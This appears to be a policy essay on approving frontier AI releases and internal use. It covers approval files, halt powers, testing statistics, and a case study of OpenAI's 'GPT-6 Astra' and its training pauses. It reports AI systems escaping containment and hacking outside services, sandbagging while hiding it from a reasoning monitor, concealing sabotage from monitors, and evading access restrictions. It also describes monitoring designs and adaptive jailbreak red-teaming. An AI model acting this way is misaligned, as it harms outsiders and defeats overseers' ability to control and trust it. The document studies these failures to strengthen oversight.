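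A better rule would leave the final decision with the chief executive but make overruling the advisers slower and more visible. The chief executive would write down the reasons for overruling them, and the company would automatically send these and the advisers' own reasons to the board committee. Except for urgent repairs, the release would then wait three days so that the committee could intervene while it was still easy to stop. A chief executive with good reasons would lose little. The rule would not help much if the committee always agreed with the chief executive, so the company would also need to choose committee members carefully.

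### When the decider's pay depends on the launch

A head of AI who will get a large bonus if a model launches by the end of the quarter should not decide alone whether it is ready. Even an honest person in this position may find the favourable evidence more convincing. The 2011 bank guidance makes the related point that people have more incentive to challenge a model when the bank designs their pay well and separates them from the team that built it.

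Anthropic's policy bars outside reviewers, anyone above them in their organisation, and the organisation itself from having a financial interest in the company. The policy contains no similar rule for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's Code gives incentives for objective risk assessment as an example of a healthy risk culture, which leaves companies to decide what those incentives should be.

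The simplest remedy is to remove launch dates and early sales from the bonus targets of everyone who prepares the evidence, challenges it or decides on it. If someone already has such a bonus, they can step aside for that decision, or the company can require a second signature from someone who doesn't have one. The company could also hold back part of the bonus for a few years and cancel it if investigators later find that the person ignored clear warnings.

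Shares are a harder case because senior staff at AI companies commonly own them, and excluding every shareholder might leave nobody who understands the model well enough to decide. Shares can also encourage caution, because a serious accident would probably lower their value. But they encourage much less caution about harms that fall mainly on the public or emerge after the decider has sold. It therefore matters most that the overseers have no financial stake in the launch. They need less technical knowledge than the decider, so the company has more candidates to choose from.

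### When a model must come down at night

At three in the morning, a monitoring system detects dozens of accounts using a newly released model to break into hospital networks. The chief executive is on a flight, and the safety group does not meet until Tuesday. The engineer on duty can see the attacks but does not know whether she is allowed to switch the model off.

The company should have settled this before the release. It can give the engineer standing authority to act under written conditions and set out the steps she should take in order: suspend the accounts, disable the feature they are exploiting, return to an earlier version, and shut the model down only if the other steps fail. Shutdown comes last because it can itself do harm, for example if a hospital relies on the same model. She should have to tell the decider within an hour or so, and the company should promise not to punish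 her for an honest mistake.

Returning to an earlier version works only if the company has kept one that it approved and can still run. The earlier version may also have flaws that the new one fixed, so the release approval should state which version to fall back on.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies about five kinds of emergency preparation, including a tested ability to roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year, and a named incident commander with a 24-hour duty roster. Z.ai, a Chinese developer without a published safety framework, reported having all five. OpenAI reported having staff on call and being able to roll back a model quickly, as it did in 2025 after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies.

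These answers mostly concern technical ability, not who has the authority to use it. OpenAI's public description of its incident response plan covers judging severity, notifying internal teams and containing harm, but does not identify who can take a model offline. Its *Preparedness Framework* includes a fast track for urgent risks, in which the chair of the Safety Advisory Group works with company leadership on an immediate response. This would be too slow for the engineer if she had to reach both the chair and company leadership first.

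### Letting more people stop a model than release one

A duty engineer with standing authority can end a release, at least temporarily, despite having no power to approve one. A company could do the same before release by letting the head of security, the lead tester or a board member halt a launch that only the chief executive can approve.

The main argument for giving more people the power to stop a launch is that wrongly stopping a good model delays the company by days or weeks, while wrongly releasing a dangerous one may cause permanent harm. It also creates more chances to catch a fault that the decider missed.

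Letting any one of several reviewers stop a release catches more faulty models but also delays more sound ones. Suppose that one model in twenty has a serious hidden fault, and that a reviewer notices such a fault 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound model 5% of the time. If five reviewers judge independently and any of them can stop the release, the chance of catching a fault rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance of stopping a sound model rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. For every 100 models, the four extra reviewers would stop about 2.7 more faulty ones and delay about 17 more sound ones. This is worthwhile if releasing a faulty model does more than about six times as much damage as delaying a sound one.

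The damage could easily be thousands of times greater for models that could help someone cause mass deaths, but it might not be six times greater for a small update to a writing assistant. The calculation also overstates the benefit of a larger group, because real reviewers do not judge independently. If all five read the same report, they may all miss the same fault, and the other four would add little. The company would do better to give the power to people who see different evidence, such as a security engineer, a biologist and someone who handles user complaints.

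Another objection is that people may use the power to win unrelated disputes, or threaten to use it to get something else they want. The decider may also become less careful, expecting someone else to catch any problem. OpenAI's rule against filibusters reflects a reasonable fear that a group could block a decision indefinitely without having to defend its position.

Most of these problems come from halts that last too long. A company could let a few named people halt a release for 48 hours if they give written reasons. The halt would then end unless the decider or the board committee extended it. Repeated halts on the same grounds would need new evidence. The rule should be stricter for a model that is halted after release, which would stay offline until the decider approved its return, even if the person who stopped it had changed their mind.

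When a decision at Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust must all approve the Risk Report, so any one of them can block it.

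## What pre-deployment approval should require

Whoever decides on a release needs the whole case for it in one approval file, which becomes the record after the decision. The parts of the file build on one another, because testers can't choose useful tests until they know who will use the model and what those users might do with it, and nobody can judge the remaining risk without the test results.

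### The contents of an approval file

Alder, the imaginary developer whose model finds security flaws in software, could start its file with the use it wants to approve. The entry should be narrower than "general release", for example "version 4.2 with the standard filter, for business customers whose identity we have checked, to look for flaws in their own software, without internet access". This example describes the system as well as the model, and any use it doesn't cover needs a new approval.

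Threat scenarios come next, and each one describes who might cause severe harm, what steps they would take, and which step is too hard for them today. A gang that knows how to blackmail hospitals but can't break into their networks would gain much more from Alder's model than a gang that can already break in. Some scenarios should involve no criminal, because a model that acts on its own may do damage that nobody asked for.

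Capability tests then measure whether the model can do the hard step. Testers should use a version that rarely refuses, since a refusal hides an ability the model still has. The file should also state which tools the model had and how long the testers let it work, because a model that fails after an hour may succeed if given a day.

For the safeguard tests, Alder puts the filter back and has people attack it. Alder should also count how many legitimate requests the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, but customers would soon demand a weaker one.

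In the file, Alder then compares the residual risk with a criterion it wrote before the tests. The criterion has to be one the model could fail, which rules out "the risk is acceptable." Alder might require, for example, that a skilled team with two weeks and full knowledge of the filter cannot get working help with an attack on a hospital. Experts could argue about whether two weeks is long enough, but they could all tell whether the model had passed.

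The file also lists the conditions of approval and names someone to check that each one is still met. If Alder's case assumes that only vetted customers have access, and the sales team later opens a free trial to anyone with an email address, the case no longer holds.

Alder also lists the circumstances that would void the approval. Most are outside its control, such as someone publishing a trick that gets past the filter on most requests, or a new tool that lets the model work unattended for a week. If one occurs, the model goes back to the decider. The list is easier to agree on before launch than after thousands of customers depend on the model.

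The last part of the file is a tested way to withdraw the model. Alder could switch it off for a small group of customers and measure how long it keeps answering after the shutdown order, including on any machines run by a cloud partner. It should also check that the fallback version still works with its own filter. If Alder plans to publish the weights, it has to leave this part blank, and the rest of the file must justify an irreversible release.

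### OpenAI's two reports

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides most of this material between two reports. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected computers, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger.

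Staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by human experts. The group also considers how reliable each test is, so the scores alone do not determine its decision.

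For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also compile a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the residual risk, and any limitations of the evidence. The group then makes its recommendation, in which it may recommend stronger safeguards or narrower conditions, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework does not require a withdrawal plan in either report.

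This sequence depends heavily on the first report. If the group wrongly concludes that a model is below High, it can recommend taking no further action, and nobody has to examine the safeguards.

A single round of capability tests is best treated as a lower bound on what a model can do, as OpenAI does in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The tests show what the model did with the instructions, tools and time that the testers gave it. After release, many more people will try it, with better tools over time, and they may find that it can do much more.

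OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public report on a model released that September, shows how test results can depend on time limits and on how refusals are scored. In one test, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a web browser, so testers who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. On a set of questions about the practical side of making biological weapons, it scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. But it had refused many of the questions, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers.

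A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the result does not show that it would do this unprompted, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

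OpenAI responds to this uncertainty by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. As a result, some harmless models will have expensive safeguards and refuse useful work. This seems reasonable when the alternative is to skip the Safeguards Report for a dangerous model.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* also adds a commitment that the older document lacks. OpenAI commits to recording why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification, much like Alder's list of voiding circumstances. However, the two frameworks cover different harms. The newer one includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A Safeguards Report limited to harms involving thousands of deaths could omit harms that the law covers.

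### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose Alder wants to claim that its model takes a dangerous action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. Alder tests the model on n tasks and sees no failures. If the tasks are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls as p rises, so Alder can use the value of p at which it equals 5% as a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

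Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, Alder needs about 30,000 clean tasks. A hundred clean tasks are compatible with a failure rate of 3%. If Alder sees one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and Alder would need about 47,000 tasks in total, with no second failure, to reach 1 in 10,000.

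A test of GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family as Astra, was large enough to support a claim of this kind. OpenAI simulated how the model would have handled 50,319 internal coding tasks and labelled any misaligned behaviour. It found 42 cases at severity level 3 or above and none at level 4. If the tasks were independent, the upper bound on the rate of level 4 cases is 3/50,319, or about 1 in 17,000.

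That figure covers only failures that the labelling caught, on tasks like those of OpenAI's own staff, and the company warns that outside use differs. In 4.8% of the tasks, the model's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test, and it may have behaved better in those. For a popular product handling a million tasks a day, a rate of 1 in 17,000 would mean about 60 serious failures daily.

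Repeated runs of the same task may not be independent. Suppose Alder writes 300 tasks and runs each one 100 times, which gives 30,000 results. If a few kinds of task always cause a failure and the rest never do, the repeats add almost no information. The bound on the failure rate is then closer to 3/300, or 1 in 100, than to 3/30,000.

The calculation doesn't work for attackers, because it assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. An attacker sees how the model refuses and changes her approach, so each attempt depends on the last. Once she finds a method that works, she can reuse it and share it with others. A filter that blocked 30,000 test attacks could then fail on nearly every request that uses her method.

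A better measure is how much effort it takes to get past the model's safeguards. In one set of tests, OpenAI used automated attackers that adapted to the model's answers. The model passed only if it withstood every attempt, and OpenAI reported how the pass rate changed as the number of attempts increased. In another exercise, automated attackers could see the model's private reasoning and the rules behind its filters. One part of this work used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips.

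These searches found new ways to get help with exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws), and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Four outside companies also attacked the model and its safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is useful evidence about how hard the safeguards are to break, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

A repaired system also needs new tests. If Alder blocks the attack its testers found and then runs the same attack again, a pass shows only that the repair works on that attack. To learn whether the system would resist other attacks, Alder needs to try new ones, preferably from people who did not design the repair.

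### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply all this to Astra, a model still in development. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability, its highest threshold. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

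A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first notice.

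Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. But in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it remembered from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test and used two previously unknown flaws.

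OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a browser and an operating system to attack, without offering any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to develop an attack that worked on a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. Astra took over the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. The two sets of tests may have differed in their targets or in how long the model worked. OpenAI relied on the more worrying evidence, which was the right choice if capability tests give a lower bound on what a model can do.

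OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A criminal might use it to spread a self-copying attack through common software, disrupt industrial equipment, or break into the financial system and cause billions of dollars in losses. Or Astra might carry out an attack without being asked.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse and added filters and account checks to address the first danger. On its own, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests written to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would still need to catch about one in twelve of these requests.

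The second danger had already occurred in an earlier incident, when AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried.

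On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Whoever decided on the release needed that caution beforehand. The full Safeguards Report may already have included it, but OpenAI keeps that report private, partly because it could help attackers.

OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at hiding sabotage from monitors when told to. The company released it anyway because Astra seemed less prone to misbehave, and because monitors with access to both its actions and its reasoning caught nearly all of the sabotage. The evidence that Astra is less prone to misbehave comes from tests it may sometimes recognise as tests, so the monitoring results probably deserve more weight. However, OpenAI's working system did not always rate the sabotage as urgent enough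 to alert the security team.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also set Astra to refuse more requests from accounts that looked risky.

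These limits make a large difference. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involved writing an exploit to show that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. An approval to release Astra that didn't specify the level of access would cover two products with very different risks.

The safeguards also vary with how customers connect to the model. OpenAI's new monitor can pause or end a conversation if Astra seems to be acting without permission. But on one developer interface, the monitor can't link some requests to one another, so it can raise an alert but can't pause the work. A good approval file would list each interface separately.

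The weakest part of the case is the standard OpenAI applied. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It does not appear to have published a new version before or since releasing Astra.

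The remaining test was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Long before Astra, ailabwatch had objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this wording is almost meaningless because it would fit any level of danger. OpenAI could reply that it set stricter requirements in August, described many of them publicly and held back work that failed to meet them. The process delayed parts of the release and restricted who could use the strongest features, but outsiders still can't tell what result would have made OpenAI refuse to approve it.

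OpenAI may be moving towards a clearer standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, describes the company's long-term goal as the "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing the framework for this.

**Withdrawal.** Taking Astra offline would probably mean moving its users back to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is worse at hacking but much easier to trick. OpenAI would also have to keep Sol's own filters running, because some of them read patterns inside the model and work only on that model. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. An approval file should also contain a measured time for withdrawing a public model from millions of users, which is a different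 task.

### Approval and disclosure

The system card informed the public about a decision OpenAI had already made. Two sets of rules require such documents around the time of a release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under SB 53, a developer publishes a transparency report on its website.

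| | Approval file | EU Model Report | SB 53 transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The decider | The AI Office | The public |
| When it is due | Before the decision | By the time the model goes on the EU market, with a short extension in some cases | Before release or at the same time |
| Main contents | The evidence, criterion, conditions and withdrawal plan | A description of the model, its risks and safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead | Intended uses and restrictions and, from large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk |
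| Does release need the reader's consent? | Yes | No | No |

The EU report is much closer to an approval file. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made the decision, and what could make its reasoning fail. Writing this down may help a company notice that it has no good answer. Under the Code, the developer may also submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The supervisor then gets the reasons first, but may not see the supporting evidence until people are already using the model.

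SB 53 requires less, but it makes the required documents public. A researcher could compare a developer's safety framework with its transparency report and point out a missing test. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, so the researcher might not learn whether the developer skipped the test or just left it out of the report.

A company can comply with both rules and still make a poor decision. It could accurately report that its testers had four days and found a serious weakness, and that it released the model anyway. If the company writes the approval file first, it can produce the public report more easily and has less room to embellish it.

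Companies should also keep the two documents separate. OpenAI revised Astra's system card several times in September, correcting some health test scores and adding newer models. Those changes helped readers, but an investigator judging the September 3 decision needs the evidence as it stood that day.

### Approving one specific use

A deployer needs a separate approval for the job it has in mind. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget set out a process for US federal agencies in memo M-25-21. Such memos can be short-lived, and this one replaced a memo that was only a year old.

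The memo focuses on "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before an agency uses such a system, it must test it under realistic working conditions and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and the plan for reassessment. It also includes an independent review from within the agency and a formal acceptance of the risk. The agency must train the staff who will use the system, ensure that humans can intervene, and give people a way to appeal.

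Several of these requirements have no equivalent in a developer's file. OpenAI can't know whether a benefits office has enough staff to handle appeals, or whether its clerks will check the model's suggestions or just accept them. The agency may have no access to the model's weights or training data. In that case, the memo allows the agency to run its own cases through the model and study the answers, or to give the vendor test data and ask for the results. The first option is better where possible, because a vendor that runs the test has an interest in the outcome.

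An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must give written reasons and review the waiver every year. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so they may want the project to succeed. Small, short pilots can also avoid the full requirements, which makes sense as long as nobody keeps renewing them.

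Suppose a benefits office wants a model to sort disability claims into "likely to qualify" and "unlikely to qualify". It tests the model on 300 typical past claims and finds no serious errors. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1 in 100. If the office handles 50,000 claims a year, the model could wrongly put up to 500 people in the "unlikely" group. The office might therefore approve the model only for finding strong claims that staff can pay sooner, and have a person decide all the others without seeing the model's answer.

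## Approval for training and internal use

A developer's staff may use a model for months before the developer writes an approval file for its public release. They may let it write the company's code, run experiments and help build its successor. Whether this earlier use needs approval depends on when "deployment" begins.

### When deployment begins

Many people date deployment from public release, but it could also begin when employees first use the model for real work, or when the model can first affect anything outside the computers set aside for it. This last point can come during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what scored well. If the tasks involve running code or using online tools, an unfinished model is already acting on real computers.

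OpenAI gives "internal deployment" a narrow meaning. According to 日本時事新聞, it begins when employees can use a model outside the isolated research environment, for example in a staff version of ChatGPT. Anything researchers do with the model inside that environment belongs to the research stage, even when the use is extensive. OpenAI mentions setting 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics at this stage. Those agents would already count as deployed under the broader meaning of the term, which covers any use inside or outside the company.

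A training run is not deployment under either meaning, because nobody relies on the model's work yet. But if the model has tools, its actions can still affect other people, so the run needs approval for much the same reason as deployment does. A company could avoid disputes over what counts as deployment by basing its approval requirements on what the model can access. It would require one approval before a model first runs code, and another before the model gets access to the internet, company systems or staff outside the research team.

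OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development. This looser wording leaves the timing to the company, so a research team could delay the assessment until release without violating that sentence.

### Why a review at release can come too late

A model with tools can do harm before release, without any outside user, and a release review comes too late to prevent it. The model may also be riskier inside the company than after release. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have completed their safety training. Testers may have switched off some safeguards to see what a model can do, and employees may have versions with fewer restrictions than the public product.

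Anthropic also warns that a model with enough access and autonomy could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects this risk to arise first inside major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The people reviewing a release would then be relying on evidence the model had corrupted.

The incident at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing its models with reduced safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*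 (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which it does not name.

According to 日本時事新聞, the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review at public release would therefore never have covered it. OpenAI began its security response on July 5, the day after an internal service involved in the incident failed. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

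An earlier approval step might not have helped, because a reviewer who trusted the isolation might have approved the same test. But the reviewer would have had a reason to ask who was watching the models and what would happen if the isolation failed. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools.

### Cost and thin evidence

Reviewing models this early has drawbacks. A frontier developer runs many experiments, and if each one has to wait for a committee, researchers will lose time and may start describing their work in ways that avoid review. A company that slows down alone may also fall behind its rivals. OpenAI makes this point in proposing common rules that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable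 AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not yet settle where the first threshold would be or how to pass the check.

Approval decisions also rest on little evidence. Nobody can test the finished model before a training run, because it does not exist yet. The model keeps changing during the run, so a test result may be out of date within days. Testing can itself be dangerous; the July incident happened during a test.

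A finished model can still behave in ways its developer did not expect. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. After OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, including getting around restrictions on its access. OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

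OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The test is better evidence that the repair worked than of how the model would behave in new situations, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures.

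In this case, tests before internal use were not enough, and OpenAI learned what was wrong by letting people use the model. But it could learn this safely only because it had limited access, monitored the model and kept the ability to stop it. Someone has to decide on those safeguards before internal use begins.

An early reviewer can also ask for evidence that does not depend on the new model. The company can test the isolated environment with its existing models, check that the monitoring works, and measure how long a shutdown takes. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research environment. A new model might escape even if they could not, so these tests can justify a short, narrow approval better than a broad one.

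To reduce the number of separate reviews, a company could approve a class of similar experiments at once. A standing rule might be enough for small runs without tools, while the largest runs and any with new kinds of access would each need their own decision. The Future of Life Institute has recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. This would still allow small trials, which are often the best way to gather evidence about those risks.

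### OpenAI's training pause

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working in research clusters on any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

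OpenAI also slowed down because it had found in early August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

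OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools.

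OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computation a model uses when it runs) of the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, the company can do about 83% (1/1.2) as much of this work as it could without monitoring. This overhead is substantial, but it applies only to monitored work and varies widely between tasks.

The hold on the largest run is close to a checkpoint, because it delays the run until OpenAI has tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behave as intended. But OpenAI has not published what result would let the run begin or who would decide, so outsiders can't tell whether the run will start because the evidence is good enough or because the company has waited long enough.

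OpenAI does not appear to have announced whether the run has started. It had resumed training its most capable models by September 20, when it paused this training again after an agent on a training task reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. The pause lasted until October 1, while OpenAI investigated and added two independent layers of protection. On October 23, it published an account of how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences, but the account could refer to other runs.

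In the September case, according to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. If this was a highest-priority alert, the teams went well past the 30 minutes they had to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's software now pauses the work automatically if it detects that a research model has reached the internet.

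### Decisions and monitoring at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Decision before the stage begins | Monitoring |
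|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access | No separate approval apparent | All activity by frontier models |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Safety review, including tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily monitors can detect unsafe actions | All activity by frontier models |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Safety review, with further tests and, for the most capable models, outside testers | Most uses, plus later investigation of suspicious accounts |

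OpenAI therefore has decision points before internal and external deployment. These seem to have some effect, since OpenAI reports delaying some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Who makes the decisions is less clear. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them, and the Safety Advisory Group "may" check them at each stage, so the group might not see every case.

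At the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not think that training a model to behave well is yet enough to prevent harm. Its software can stop a run, and staff must then decide whether to restart it, but OpenAI does not appear to require a separate approval before every frontier run begins.

On September 28, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to a given context. For a training run, that context would be the isolated environment and the tools available in it. The documentation would create a checkpoint only if someone had to read it and could stop the run.

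The move to internal deployment deserves the most attention. OpenAI calls it a major change in risk because the model leaves isolation and can act directly on the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this move, OpenAI adds the same filters against cyber and biological misuse that it uses for the public. It also requires staff who use its coding tool to have software review potentially dangerous actions by default. These safeguards are strong against individual bad actions but do less to address the risk from faster AI research, which can grow without any public release. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra in its High category for AI self-improvement, so reviewers of its internal use should also ask how much research the company plans to hand over to it.

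### Reporting after internal use has begun

Some duties take effect only once a model is in use. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic must produce an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

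Suppose a company starts using a model internally on January 10 and determines on March 1 that it is much more dangerous than earlier models. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the analysis would be due by March 31, more than eleven weeks after internal use began. If the company didn't determine this until May, the deadline would move to June. The rule requires prompt analysis once a company recognises the danger, but doesn't limit how long the company can take to recognise it.

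A quarterly summary falls due whether or not anyone has declared a model dangerous, so a slow determination can't postpone it. But a developer may train and replace a model within three months, and it can propose a different schedule. The duty also covers assessments that the developer has made, so the summary will be thin if the assessment is.

Neither duty is a checkpoint on its own. Each has a trigger and produces a record, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to approve the internal use, and Anthropic can use the model while it writes the analysis. A report could become part of a checkpoint if a named person had to decide, on receiving it, whether the use should continue. This would be a review of existing use, so it could not replace prior approval.

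Reports still give people outside the company a chance to notice a pattern, but they depend on the company to find and disclose its own problems. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's experimental agents had escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state claims that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of the incidents (Focal News, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*, 2026) and stonewalled state investigations (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). California still has to prove these claims. If they are true, people who relied on OpenAI's disclosures knew about roughly a third of the incidents.

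### What an internal-use approval should contain

An approval for internal use can be much shorter than one for a public release. It should state what the model may do, what it can reach, who is watching it, and which result would stop the work. Alder, the imaginary developer, might write this for its model that finds security flaws:

| Part | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Find flaws in Alder's own software and draft repairs |
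| Access | A copy of the code, with no internet connection and no passwords. At most 20 copies of the model run at once, and an engineer approves every repair. |
| Monitoring | Software checks every action, and the engineer on duty answers each serious alert within 30 minutes |
| Result that stops work | One confirmed breach of an access limit, or any failure of the monitoring |

**Permitted tasks.** "Research" would be too broad an entry, because it could cover both summarising papers and rewriting the filters for the next model. Alder's entry excludes work on the model's successor. Many developers want their models mainly for that work, so they may not accept a ban. They could instead allow it if a person reviews every change to the successor's tests, training goals and safeguards.

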